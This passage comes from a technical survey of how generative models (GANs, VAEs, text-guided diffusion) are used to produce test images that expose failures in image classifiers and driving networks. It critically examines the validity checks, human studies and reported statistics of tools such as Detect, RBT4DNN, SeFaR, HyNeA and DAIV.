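LATTE's main advantage over Mimicry is speed. It also produced a wider range of wrong answers for each seed, because its anchors lie in many directions, while a boundary search tends to find the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The table counts every image on which the network's answer differs from its answer on the seed, but Duan and colleagues do not treat such changes as definite errors. As a partial check, they measured how far each image was from its seed in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. On digits, the average distance was 0.11 for LATTE, 0.13 for SINVAD and 0.16 for Mimicry. A short distance suggests that an image still looks like its seed overall, but not that its correct label is the same, since a "30" can become an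 "80" with very little change to the picture.

### Entanglement and edits to a single feature

When one latent number controls several visible features, researchers call this *entanglement*. Suppose a search raises one number in the code of a "no passing" sign, and this brightens the background and shrinks the sign. If the recogniser then fails, the tester cannot tell which change caused the failure, a problem that also arises with photographs.

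StyleGAN reduces entanglement in two stages. The network that turns z into w learns to spread the image's features more evenly over the code. Each layer of the generator then converts w into *style channels*, and a single channel often controls one recognisable feature, such as whether a face has glasses. Chen and colleagues cite disentanglement scores of 0.54 for w and 0.75 for the style channels, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means that each number affects only one feature. Mimicry mixes whole layers of w, so each step usually changes many features together.

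Chen and colleagues built a tool called Detect that changes one style channel at a time. For a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph wears glasses, it works like this:

1. Generate a face and use gradients to find the channels that most affect the classifier's score, at most 15 in each coarse or middle layer and 5 in each fine layer.
2. Change one of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that lowers the score, and keep it if the score falls by at least 40%.
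3. Show the original face, the changed face and a map of the differences to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures. Ask whether the glasses have changed. A majority vote over several faces decides for each channel.
4. If the glasses are unchanged, record that the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature.
5. If they have changed, adjust the channel until the image reaches the decision boundary, and let the vision-language model give it a new label.

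Step 3 deals with part of the oracle problem. A changed answer is a fault if only the eyebrows moved, but it may be correct if the glasses disappeared.

The main experiment compared a ResNet50 network, fully trained on the task, with SWAG, a pretrained transformer in which only the last layers were trained on it. Their accuracy was similar, at 99.70% for ResNet50 and 99.17% for SWAG. For ResNet50, 65% of the channels that strongly affected the result were relevant to glasses, compared with 41% for SWAG. This was unexpected because SWAG had a reputation for ignoring irrelevant features. ResNet50's irrelevant channels concerned details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's concerned face width, lighting and exposure.

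These percentages are not error rates. The score in step 2 is the raw output before it is converted into a probability, and it can fall by 40% with almost no effect on the answer. If the score drops from 10 to 6, for instance, the probability of glasses falls only from 99.995% to 99.8%. The method shows which features a network responds to, but the tester still has to check whether that response ever causes a wrong answer.

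Chen and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement also remains a problem. A channel that removes glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows or the shading around them. They count such a channel as relevant and ignore the side effect. Their totals suggest that the distinction between relevant and irrelevant channels is not always clear. For SWAG, they list 39 relevant and 56 irrelevant channels but only 60 in total, so some channels seem to appear in both groups.

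Changing a single channel is fast and leaves most of the image unchanged. In the glasses task, Detect took 1.3 seconds per test, compared with 97 for Mimicry, and its images stayed much closer to the originals. But changing one feature isn't enough to reach some boundaries. On a car detector, Mimicry got closer to the boundary, possibly because that detector fails only after larger changes to the whole image.

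Chen and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet50 on a mixture of 80% real photographs and 20% generated faces with corrected labels. Accuracy on held-out generated boundary images rose from 93.5% to 100%. Accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%, which left almost no room for improvement.

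## Experiments that control variation with text and diffusion models

A search of a latent space can produce thousands of failures, but the tester then has to work out what they have in common. With a diffusion model that accepts text, the tester instead starts by naming a condition, such as fog or a green car, then generates images that should show it and counts the failures. The count means little unless the images actually show the condition and still belong to the intended class.

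### Prompts, structure, fine-tuning and edits

A *prompt* describes the wanted image in words. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε(without) + s × (ε(with) − ε(without)).

The number s is the *guidance scale*. At s = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values make the image follow the text more closely, but they reduce variety and eventually distort the picture. A *negative prompt*, used in the prediction that would otherwise have no prompt, pushes the image away from what it describes. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), which generates images to reveal rare failures of vehicle detectors, uses a negative prompt that includes "low resolution" and "cartoons". If the model follows the main prompt, that prompt sets the subject and the named conditions, while the viewpoint,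 the layout and anything unmentioned depend on the random starting noise.

*Structural conditioning* fixes the layout with a second picture, such as an edge map or a label map. The usual method, ControlNet, freezes the diffusion model, copies some of its layers and trains the copies on images paired with prompts and structural pictures. The output of layer j becomes

zⱼ = Fⱼ(zⱼ₋₁) + γGⱼ(zⱼ₋₁ + c),

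where Fⱼ is the frozen layer, Gⱼ is its trained copy, c is the encoded structural picture and γ is the strength of the control. With γ = 0 the original model runs unchanged. An edge map holds outlines in place but leaves colour, material and light free.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) fine-tunes a generator on a small set of images with little computation. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W′ = W + BA. If W is 3,000 × 3,000 and the thin matrices have an inner dimension of 16, training adjusts 96,000 numbers instead of nine million. LoRA can make generated images match the look of a particular camera or type of scene, but it can't set the layout of any single image.

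*Instruction-based editing* changes an existing photograph according to a command such as "change season to autumn". InstructPix2Pix, an editor of this kind, has one guidance scale for the photograph and another for the command. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that too much weight on the command can change the shape of a road, while too much on the photograph can leave the edit barely visible. *Inpainting* is stricter because it repaints only the region that the tester marks with a mask.

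### A stop sign half covered by snow at dusk

If a tester prompts a generator for "a stop sign half covered by snow at dusk", the generator may put the snow on the street and leave the sign clean. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that text-to-image models still struggle to give each object its own attributes and to follow counts and spatial relations. The generator may also cover the whole sign, so that the label no longer holds. The tester does not know where the sign is in the image, so a detector has to find it before a classifier can read it. If the detector misses the most heavily covered signs, the hardest images drop out of the test.

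Editing a real photograph starts with the right label, a known position and the right camera, but the editing model may add too little snow or turn the letters into nonsense. The request also combines two changes, snow and dusk. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, found no model or dataset designed to carry out several independent instructions together, and most methods apply them one after another. If dusk comes first, the snow edit may brighten the scene again.

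An edge map of a clean stop sign, used as a structural condition, preserves the octagon but also the outlines of all four letters. Strong control therefore makes it harder to cover the letters with snow, while weak control lets the octagon lose its shape. The tester can avoid this conflict by erasing the edges from the half of the sign that the snow should hide. The prompt has to specify dusk, because the map contains no information about light or colour.

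It seems safest to mask exactly half of the sign in a photograph, inpaint snow there, and then change the light to dusk in a separate edit. The mask specifies the snow-covered area in pixels, which a text prompt cannot do reliably. The result still needs checking. If a generator gets the sign, the snow and the dusk right in 90% of images each, and the mistakes are independent, only about 73% of the images satisfy the whole request. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), an editor for driving scenes, keeps an image with an object removed only if a vision-language model accepts it and its edges pass a similarity test. An edge test could reject a correct snow-covered sign, since the snow is supposed to hide edges. Separate checks for the sign, the snow and the light would suit this case better.

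A stop sign is an easy case because its octagonal shape remains recognisable under snow. If snow covers half of a "30" sign, only the 0 may be visible, and nobody can then identify the sign's class.

### From a written requirement to a test

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, turn written requirements into tests. Each requirement has the form "if P, then the network shall Q", where P describes the image and Q the permitted outputs. One of them, based on Virginia's driving code, forbids acceleration when a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The method has five steps:

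1. Write P with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres" and "in the same lane".
2. Label the training images with these terms. For digits, a program measures height, slant and thickness. For driving scenes, it reads the terms from a graph of the positions of cars, lanes and lights. For faces and animals, a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions.
3. Select the training images that satisfy P and use them to fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, by LoRA. Each requirement has its own LoRA.
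4. Generate new images with P as the prompt.
5. Run the system under test and record a failure whenever its output violates Q.

Q eases the oracle problem because it does not have to specify the single correct output. For example, a network that should brake passes as long as it does not accelerate. A failure therefore indicates a serious error, but a pass is only weak evidence of correct behavior, since a network that holds its speed also passes.

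The researchers wrote 23 requirements: six for handwritten digits, six for faces with glasses, seven for a driving network in the Carla simulator and four for animals in ImageNet. For the first three groups, they trained a classifier for each glossary term to check whether the generated images satisfied P. By this measure, 91.9% did. The rate was lowest for driving images, with an average of 82.3% and a minimum of 65%. However, the classifiers wrongly rejected some images. The researchers inspected eight images for the lowest-scoring requirement, four of which the classifiers had rejected, and found only one doubtful.

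They then ran ten rounds of 1,000 tests for each requirement. Most requirements had pass rates above 90%. For each of the ten cases below 90%, several of the researchers inspected 30 failures, and they judged all 300 images realistic. Two of the driving cases show why a failure still needs interpretation.

One requirement is that the network shall slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The network failed very often, but the red lights in the images were far down the road. The researchers suggest that a developer might add a distance limit to the requirement.

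Another requirement is that the network shall accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres in front. All 30 sampled failures showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network had been right not to accelerate. Mozumder and colleagues report a false positive rate of 11.3% for this requirement, but that is a share of all tests, including those that passed. As a share of the sampled failures, it was 100%. They then removed pictures with cars 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning set and retrained the generator. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image did not satisfy P either, so the apparent fault in the driving network had come from the generator.

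The researchers think the generator had not learned the exact distance. The word "no" may have contributed, because *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) identifies negation, counting and spatial relations as the main weaknesses of text-to-image models, especially when a prompt combines them. A plan for sign tests would need similar phrases, such as "no other sign in view".

Three strong classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests on the ImageNet requirements. In some failures on the insect requirement, the image showed a moth on a large flower and the classifiers labeled it "daisy", an answer that a person might also accept.

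### Changing one named feature

RBT4DNN generates images that satisfy a requirement, but the images vary in many ways at once. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) start from images that a network handles correctly and change a feature that should make no difference. Their tool, SeFaR, uses a tree of features supplied by an expert. For instance, "vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour into black, green and blue.

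The program prompts Qwen-Image-Edit, an instruction-based editor, to change one feature and leave everything else unchanged. If the network then violates the requirement, a vision-language model compares the image with the original and describes the differences. A clustering program groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and the most common groups guide the next round of edits. In this way, SeFaR found that teal cars caused failures, although teal was not in the tree.

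The researchers tested three networks: the driving network from RBT4DNN, a NASA rover's detector of traffic cones and pedestrians, and a network that finds large rocks in photographs of Mars. They made 1,000 tests for each feature by editing each of 100 images ten times. According to automatic checks, 93.4% of the edited images still satisfied the requirement's condition. Of the tests, 16.3% failed.

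| Edited feature | Required behaviour | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in front: green | Do not accelerate | 39.7% |
| Vehicle in front: green truck | Do not accelerate | 25.5% |
| Vehicle in front: blue | Do not accelerate | 11.3% |
| Vehicle in front: truck | Do not accelerate | 10.5% |
| Lighting | Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | 29.1% |
| Traffic-light pole | Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | 26.7% |
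| Lighting and traffic-light pole | Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | 51.3% |
| Dust storm on Mars | Detect large rocks | 2.4% |

The colour result is persuasive because the same editor made both the blue and the green cars. If editing artefacts alone caused the failures, the failure rates would probably be similar for both colours, but the rate for green cars was more than three times as high.

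Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the network's weakness, but the evidence for this is weaker. If lighting and poles caused failures independently, 48% of the combined tests would fail, close to the observed 51.3%. Green trucks failed less often than green vehicles in general.

The largest effect, and the hardest to explain, came when SeFaR changed the whole background. The driving network then passed only 9.7% of the tests for the leftmost-lane requirement, although it had passed at least 99.7% of RBT4DNN's tests for that requirement and the starting images came from RBT4DNN's generators. Those generators imitate the network's training images, so their tests may not have included unfamiliar backgrounds. Alternatively, large edits may leave traces that disturb the network. Running the images through the editor without asking for a visible change would help separate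 these causes, but the study reports no such control.

The 16.3% average also excludes several combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures in the first round, so it overstates how often an arbitrary edit causes a failure. The researchers did not compare their method with any other.

### Steering the control network towards failures

HyNeA does not use words to choose the change. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, reverse the usual role of ControlNet. Instead of training the control network on many pairs of pictures, they adjust it separately for each test until the system under test fails. The program generates a starting image X₀ from noise, passes the system's prediction to the control network and generates an image X. It then reduces

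L = ‖X − X₀‖ + CE(prediction for X, target class).

The first term is the pixel difference from the starting image. The second is the cross-entropy, which falls as the system becomes more confident in a chosen wrong class. Gradients flow back through the system and every denoising step, but only the control network's weights change.

The researchers compared HyNeA with Mimicry, the GAN method that mixes the codes of two classes, and with GIFTbench, a population search over the latent codes of a diffusion model. The table shows the ImageNet results. The last two columns are averages over three classifiers.

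| Method | Changed predictions | Label kept, according to people | Realism (0 to 1) | Classifier runs per test | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 100% | 79% | 0.75 | 22 | 86 |
| Mimicry | 82–95% | 29% | 0.39 | 2,504 | 113 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 46% | 0.44 | 433 | 203 |

HyNeA's advantage in label preservation is large, and Mimicry's 29% fits the range of 19% to 47% that its developers reported. But the human study was small, with 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and four from GIFTbench. It collected 20 valid responses in total, and agreement between raters was only fair. Unlike the other two methods, HyNeA also needs access to the classifier's weights, which explains why it needs so few runs.

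The researchers also tested the object detector YOLOv8 on driving scenes from a diffusion model fine-tuned on images of real roads, using label maps to fix the layout. HyNeA changed the predicted class of all top five detections in every image, while GIFTbench changed 72% of them. HyNeA took 113 seconds per test and GIFTbench took 175. People did not judge these images. If HyNeA alters part of a car so much that it no longer looks like a car, then the detector is correct not to label it as one, and the pixel term in the loss does not rule this out.

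HyNeA also lacks the main benefit of text. The gradient determines what changes in the image, so a tester who collects a hundred failures again has to work out what they have in common. HyNeA is suited to testing whether a convincing image can fool the system, while SeFaR is better for testing whether a specific feature, such as snow or a green car, does.

### New weather on the same road

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of words in the prompt. One model writes a caption for a test image, and a language model lists the details that can change without affecting the correct answer. The language model then rewrites the caption with changes such as "cloudy weather" to "snowy weather". ControlNet generates the new image from the new caption and the edges of the old image.

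One experiment tested three classifiers on 125,000 images made from ImageNet. ResNet18 misclassified 53.3% of them, compared with 5.3% of the original images. That comparison exaggerates the effect. ResNet18 normally misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet's validation photographs, so the original images must have been unusually easy or the scoring lenient.

The human checks also seem inconsistent. Reviewers judged that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images had kept their label, but that only 82.7% of a sample of images misclassified by ResNet18 had done so. If 17.3% of all misclassified images had lost their label, then at least 9% of all images would have lost theirs, or about 28 of the random 300 instead of one. The 82.7% figure is the relevant one for counting true misclassifications because it comes from the apparent failures.

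A second test used SHIFT, a set of simulated driving scenes. The accuracy of a segmentation network fell by 9 percentage points on roads, 10 on vehicles and 34 on pedestrians. In the images on which survey participants agreed, they found that the generator had preserved the vehicles every time, but the pedestrians in only 11 of 13. Some of the pedestrians the network was counted as missing may therefore not have been in the generated images. Accuracy on pavements fell from 97% to 38%, but participants were not asked whether the pavements had been preserved. An edge map shows where a pavement ends but not what it is made of, so the generator could have turned some pavements into grass.

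The earlier study by Baresi and colleagues went further by testing the car as it drove. It compared three ways to change the images from the Udacity simulator: InstructPix2Pix edits, inpainting of everything except the road, and the same inpainting followed by a second pass that blends the picture, guided by an edge map. An automatic check compared the road's shape before and after the change. People agreed on their judgment of 87 image pairs, 64 of them good and 23 bad. The check accepted 48 of the good pairs and three of the bad ones. Because it covers only the road, an image can pass even if the requested dust storm is missing.

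In 108 simulations with four lane-keeping networks and nine conditions, the generated images led to 600 failures, 20 times as many as the simulator's own weather settings. Instruction editing caused the most failures. In the least familiar conditions (dust storm, forest and night), the DAVE-2 network left the road or hit something 74 times with edited images and 10 times with inpainted ones. The edited images were also the furthest from the networks' training images, and people rated them the least realistic, so their high failure count may reflect poor images as much as weak networks. The 10 failures with inpainting are better evidence of a weak network, because inpainting kept the simulator's own road until the final translation step.

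The researchers also used the Carla simulator to test a driving system that combines several sensors. They found 25 red-light violations and three collisions that earlier tests had not revealed.

### What text control gains and costs compared with GANs

DeepRoad needed a thousand frames of snow and a thousand of rain to train its GAN, but a pretrained diffusion model needs only a text description of each condition. Baresi and colleagues generated images for 52 conditions without collecting any photographs. This avoids a lot of data collection when a test plan has thousands of combinations.

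Some evidence suggests that such images carry real information about weather. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used weather-edited images for training. A detector's score for traffic signs rose from 0.083 to 0.106 in snow and from 0.057 to 0.076 in rain, but stayed at 0.100 at night. Its scores for pedestrians fell in all five conditions, although most differences were within the margin of error.

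The obvious drawback is speed. Speth's VAE search produced 86,000 small sign images in seven minutes, while HyNeA would need about 86 days for the same number of its larger images. Plain generation is much faster than HyNeA. DILLEMA generated 125,000 images in 96 hours on one graphics card, or one every 2.8 seconds. At that rate, one card would take less than two years to generate 300 images for each of the 68,800 combinations in the sign plan. A hundred cards would take about a week, though checking the images would be a greater burden than generating them.

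Diffusion models take several seconds to generate each frame, which is too slow for a car driving in a simulator, and the separate frames may not match. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion images to train a CycleGAN for each condition, which then translated the simulator's frames as the car drove. This added only 2% to the simulation time, but every condition still required training a GAN.

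Missed instructions are harder to predict. Mozumder and colleagues chose Flux because it led a public ranking of open models, but *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) notes that rankings can change substantially with the type of prompt. A generator that ranks first for portraits and landscapes may not be the best at covering half a sign with snow, so the tester has to measure how well generators follow prompts for the conditions in the plan.

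A model trained on pictures from the web also tends to reproduce what is typical of those pictures, which can differ from what is typical of a driving dataset. When RBT4DNN prompted Flux without fine-tuning it, some images had the wrong camera height or showed oncoming cars. RBT4DNN measured the difference from the driving dataset with the *kernel inception distance*, a relative of the Fréchet inception distance that works better with few images. Averaged over the seven driving requirements, the distance was 0.176 with prompts alone and 0.038 after fine-tuning, which took about 80 minutes per requirement. Fine-tuning made much less difference for faces, which are plentiful on the web. Because the measure compares the generated images with the training images that satisfy the requirement, a generator that simply copied those training images would score very well.

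Fine-tuning also requires images of the rare conditions that text prompts were meant to supply. RBT4DNN can train a LoRA for "stop sign, half covered by snow, at dusk" only if the dataset already contains such pictures, so the daytime photographs of GTSRB would not suffice. A tester could instead train one LoRA on all of the camera's images and describe the rare condition in the prompt. But when Mozumder and colleagues trained a single LoRA for all the digit requirements, its images matched each requirement less often than those from separate LoRAs.

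## Studies of whether people and automatic checks accept the generated images

Researchers have built validators that sort the generated images automatically, and have paid people to judge samples of them, to find out which generated failures are true misclassifications. The automatic and human judgements often differ.

### Two validators that measure reconstruction

The two best-known validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a VAE trained on the same images as the system under test and reject any image that the VAE reconstructs poorly. They differ in how they score the reconstruction and where they set the rejection threshold.

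Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV) comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel instead of a single value. The image's *reconstruction fidelity* is high if its real pixel values are probable under those distributions. To find the lowest acceptable fidelity, the tester needs an *anomaly set*, a second dataset of images that have the same size but show something else. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure,

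F = 2PR / (P + R).

Here P is the share of rejected images that are anomalies, and R is the share of anomalies that the threshold rejects. The best threshold reached 0.99 for digits and 0.94 for house numbers, for which the anomaly set was photographs of animals and vehicles.

SelfOracle needs no anomaly set. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed it to warn a simulated car that it was entering unfamiliar conditions. Its score is the mean squared difference between the N pixel values of an image x and those of its reconstruction x′:

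e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

These errors are always positive and have a long upper tail, so the program fits a Gamma distribution to the errors on the training images:

f(e) = β^α × e^(α − 1) × exp(−βe) / Γ(α).

The number α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold so that this share of the fitted distribution lies above it. In Stocco and Calzana's worked example, α is 15. With that value, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 1.7 times the average error, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at 2.3 times.

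Both scores measure how familiar an image is, not whether it is valid. An image in an unfamiliar style gets a poor score even if people can easily recognize what it shows. Neither validator receives the intended class, so neither can check whether the image still matches its label.

### Invalid images and coverage scores

Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, three test input generators that edit pixels. Across eight networks for digits and house numbers, DAIV rejected 42% of the tests on average, including all of DeepConcolic's.

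They then measured how these rejected images affect neuron coverage. Because a neural network has no separate part for handling invalid input, an invalid image activates many of the same neurons as a valid one, and sometimes more. In one digit network with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons (69% coverage). Adding 100 invalid images raised this to 42 (81%), so a tester who relied on coverage would have preferred the suite that included them.

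The invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of comparisons across all the networks, generators and four coverage measures. That figure is somewhat inflated because DeepConcolic, which accounted for a third of the comparisons, had no valid tests, so its invalid tests always covered at least as much. In the other two thirds, the share was a little under 60%, which is still high enough to make coverage a poor guide to a suite's quality.

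To produce more valid tests, Dola and colleagues added DAIV's fidelity score to the objective that DeepXplore maximises. With 200 seeds per network, the number of valid tests rose from 36 to 191 for the four networks trained on digits and from 85 to 141 for the four trained on house numbers. DAIV was used both to guide the search and to check its results, so the gain does not show that people would accept more of the images.

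The validator's results also depend on the model it uses. With a VAE, it rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's digits for three of the networks and under 1% for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, the validator rejected all of them. People later accepted virtually all the DLFuzz digits that Riccio and Tonella showed them. The 42% is therefore better understood as the share of images that one VAE classed as unlike its training data.

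### Riccio and Tonella's comparison with human judgement

Riccio and Tonella were the first to compare several generators using both validators and people. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations (the method of Dunn and colleagues) and DeepJanus. DeepJanus represents a digit as a set of curves and moves the curves' control points. Each generator produced 100 misclassified handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet photographs, except DeepJanus, which produced no photographs because it had no suitable way to represent them. The intended class was always "5" for the digits and house numbers, and "pizza" for the photographs.

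The judges were 220 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Two workers saw each image and either named its class or marked it as showing none. Riccio and Tonella excluded images if the two workers disagreed about validity. The table omits DeepXplore, whose brightness edits turned some images almost completely white or black.

| Images | Generator | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Accepted by people | Valid images that kept their label |
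|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Digits | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
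| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

SINVAD's house numbers show that a valid image can lose its original label. People accepted 90% of the images as valid, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5. In one of the others, people saw a clear "1". Out of 100 apparent failures, only about six were confirmed misclassifications. In most of the rest, the network may well have been right to change its answer. Small pixel edits kept the label much more often for handwritten digits, but they stay close to existing photographs and add little variety.

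Riccio and Tonella found in an earlier study that images generated to make a good classifier fail are more likely to be invalid than images generated to make a poor one fail. A good classifier has few real faults near the starting image, so the search is more likely to cause a failure by damaging the image.

On ImageNet, whether people accepted the generated images depended heavily on the search method, even when the generator was the same. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues tried to adapt SINVAD's own VAE to ImageNet in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) and found it too simple for such photographs. Riccio and Tonella had instead run SINVAD with BigGAN, the generator that Feature Perturbations uses. People accepted all 20 images from Feature Perturbations but only 60% of SINVAD's, and described the rest as showing no real object. This is probably because Feature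 Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, while SINVAD does not. The 60% figure is rough because it is based on only the ten images on which both judges agreed.

Both validators accepted all of SINVAD's ImageNet images. A VAE trained on such varied photographs learns edges and textures that it can combine to rebuild almost anything, including incoherent images. Using celebrity photographs as DAIV's anomaly set did not help, because faces share many of those edges and textures.

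The validators made the opposite error on DeepJanus's house numbers, rejecting nearly all of them although people accepted 61%. The curves produce black-and-white outlines, which the validators rejected because they look nothing like the coloured photographs in the training set. A tester who wants only realistic images might also want to exclude these outlines, since no camera would record them, but a validator that rejects them is not measuring validity.

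### How many bad images the validators catch

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people on 78% of the images. This is probably not a good match, although they call it one. People accepted most of the images, so by the paper's counts, a check that accepted everything would have agreed with people on about 88%, averaged in the same way.

The judges agreed that 95 of the images were invalid. The validator DAIV rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle rejected 29, but most or all of those correct rejections were DeepJanus's house numbers, nearly all of which the validators rejected. Neither validator correctly rejected any handwritten digits. For the two generators that search a latent space, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, the judges rejected 26 images and the validators rejected none of them.

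That last result is a particular problem for tests that use generative models, because the generator and the validator's VAE usually learn the same textures and colours from the same images. An image made of familiar textures passes the check even when its overall shape is unrecognizable.

A validator can do better if it also receives the original photograph. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a company that looks for defects in power-grid equipment. The company had trained its software on photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well it would work in Canadian weather. The company used the diffusion model InstructPix2Pix to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths to 847 photographs. People judged only 54.2% of the edited images valid.

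Ghobari and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Compute 13 measures of similarity between each edited image and its original. They include the VAE error, differences in texture and colour, and whether a segmentation network finds the same content in both.
2. Train a small classifier on pairs that people have already labelled as valid or invalid.
3. Accept the classifier's verdict wherever its confidence exceeds a set level.
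4. Ask a person to label some of the remaining pairs, retrain the classifier and return to step 3 until no pairs are left.

When people labelled 19.5% of the power-grid images, 96% of the final verdicts were correct. The study counts every human label as correct, so about 5% of the automatic verdicts were wrong. On a public set of altered CIFAR-10 photographs, people had to label 48.8% of the images to reach the same overall accuracy. Even without steps 3 and 4, the 13 measures together were on average 15% more accurate than the VAE error alone. But the method has to compare each image with an original, so it cannot check an image generated from random numbers.

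### One search with three kinds of generator

SINVAD and Feature Perturbations differ in many ways, so their results on digits and house numbers cannot show which kind of generative model is best for testing. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they fine-tuned with LoRA for each task.

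For every task and model, they generated 100 starting images and kept those that the system under test recognised. A genetic algorithm similar to SINVAD's then worked on 25 variants of each latent code, favouring those with the lowest value of

f(x) = p(intended class) − highest p(any other class).

The search stopped after 250 rounds, or earlier if f(x) fell below zero, which means that another class had overtaken the intended one. It added random noise to each new code, starting at either a ten-thousandth of the range of the latent values ("small steps") or a thousandth ("large steps"). The noise doubled after every round without progress and returned to its starting size after an improvement. As in Feature Perturbations, the program kept all values within the range seen in training.

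The resulting failures were judged by 364 crowd workers, with two workers judging each image. The table gives the number of apparent failures, how many of these were valid, and how many of the valid ones had kept their label.

| Images | Generator | Starting images recognised | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | VAE | 99 | 4 → 2 → 2 | 99 → 73 → 36 |
| Digits | GAN | 99 | 8 → 6 → 5 | 96 → 67 → 42 |
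| Digits | Diffusion | 87 | 44 → 20 → 6 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | VAE | 66 | 33 → 17 → 7 | 66 → 26 → 8 |
| House numbers | GAN | 84 | 36 → 11 → 5 | 83 → 30 → 15 |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 66 → 26 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 32 → 17 → 5 | 39 → 12 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 46 → 21 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 78 → 47 → 29 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
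| Teddy bears | VAE | 14 | 14 → 11 → 9 | 14 → 14 → 9 |
| Teddy bears | GAN | 85 | 85 → 63 → 23 | 85 → 71 → 23 |
| Teddy bears | Diffusion | 87 | 86 → 79 → 39 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | VAE | 25 | 25 → 23 → 21 | 25 → 20 → 15 |
| Pizzas | GAN | 99 | 87 → 77 → 36 | 99 → 86 → 44 |
| Pizzas | Diffusion | 73 | 71 → 70 → 65 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

With large steps, the GAN produced 83 house numbers that the network appeared to misread. People accepted 30 of them as valid, and only 15 still showed the intended digit. Counting all 83 as failures would therefore have overstated the confirmed number more than fivefold.

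On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced about seven times as many true misclassifications as the GAN when large steps were used. Of the GAN's 69 failures, 22 were valid images and 5 had the right label. Of the diffusion model's 87 failures, 54 were valid images and 37 had the right label. The paper's text gives the advantage as up to 32 times, but its table does not support that figure.

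Diffusion was much less successful with simple images. On digits with large steps, it produced 12 true misclassifications, while the GAN produced 42. Maryam and colleagues think small, plain pictures give the diffusion process too little detail, and Stable Diffusion was originally trained on colour images. A cropped speed-limit sign resembles both the simple and the more complex images, because it shows digits but comes from a street photograph. The results therefore don't clearly favour either model for signs.

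In the VAE's pizza tests with small steps, 21 of the 25 failures were true misclassifications, but this strong result may mainly show that the classifier performs poorly on low-quality images. The classifier recognised only 25 of the VAE's 100 starting images, and the search took just 13 rounds on average to make it fail. VAE photographs are poor in quality, so the classifier may have been close to failure from the start.

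### Small steps, large steps and the cost of each failure

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. Over all 15 combinations of task and generator, small steps produced 715 apparent failures, of which 271 were true misclassifications, and large steps produced 1,104, of which 363 were. The share of apparent failures that were true misclassifications fell only from 38% to 33%.

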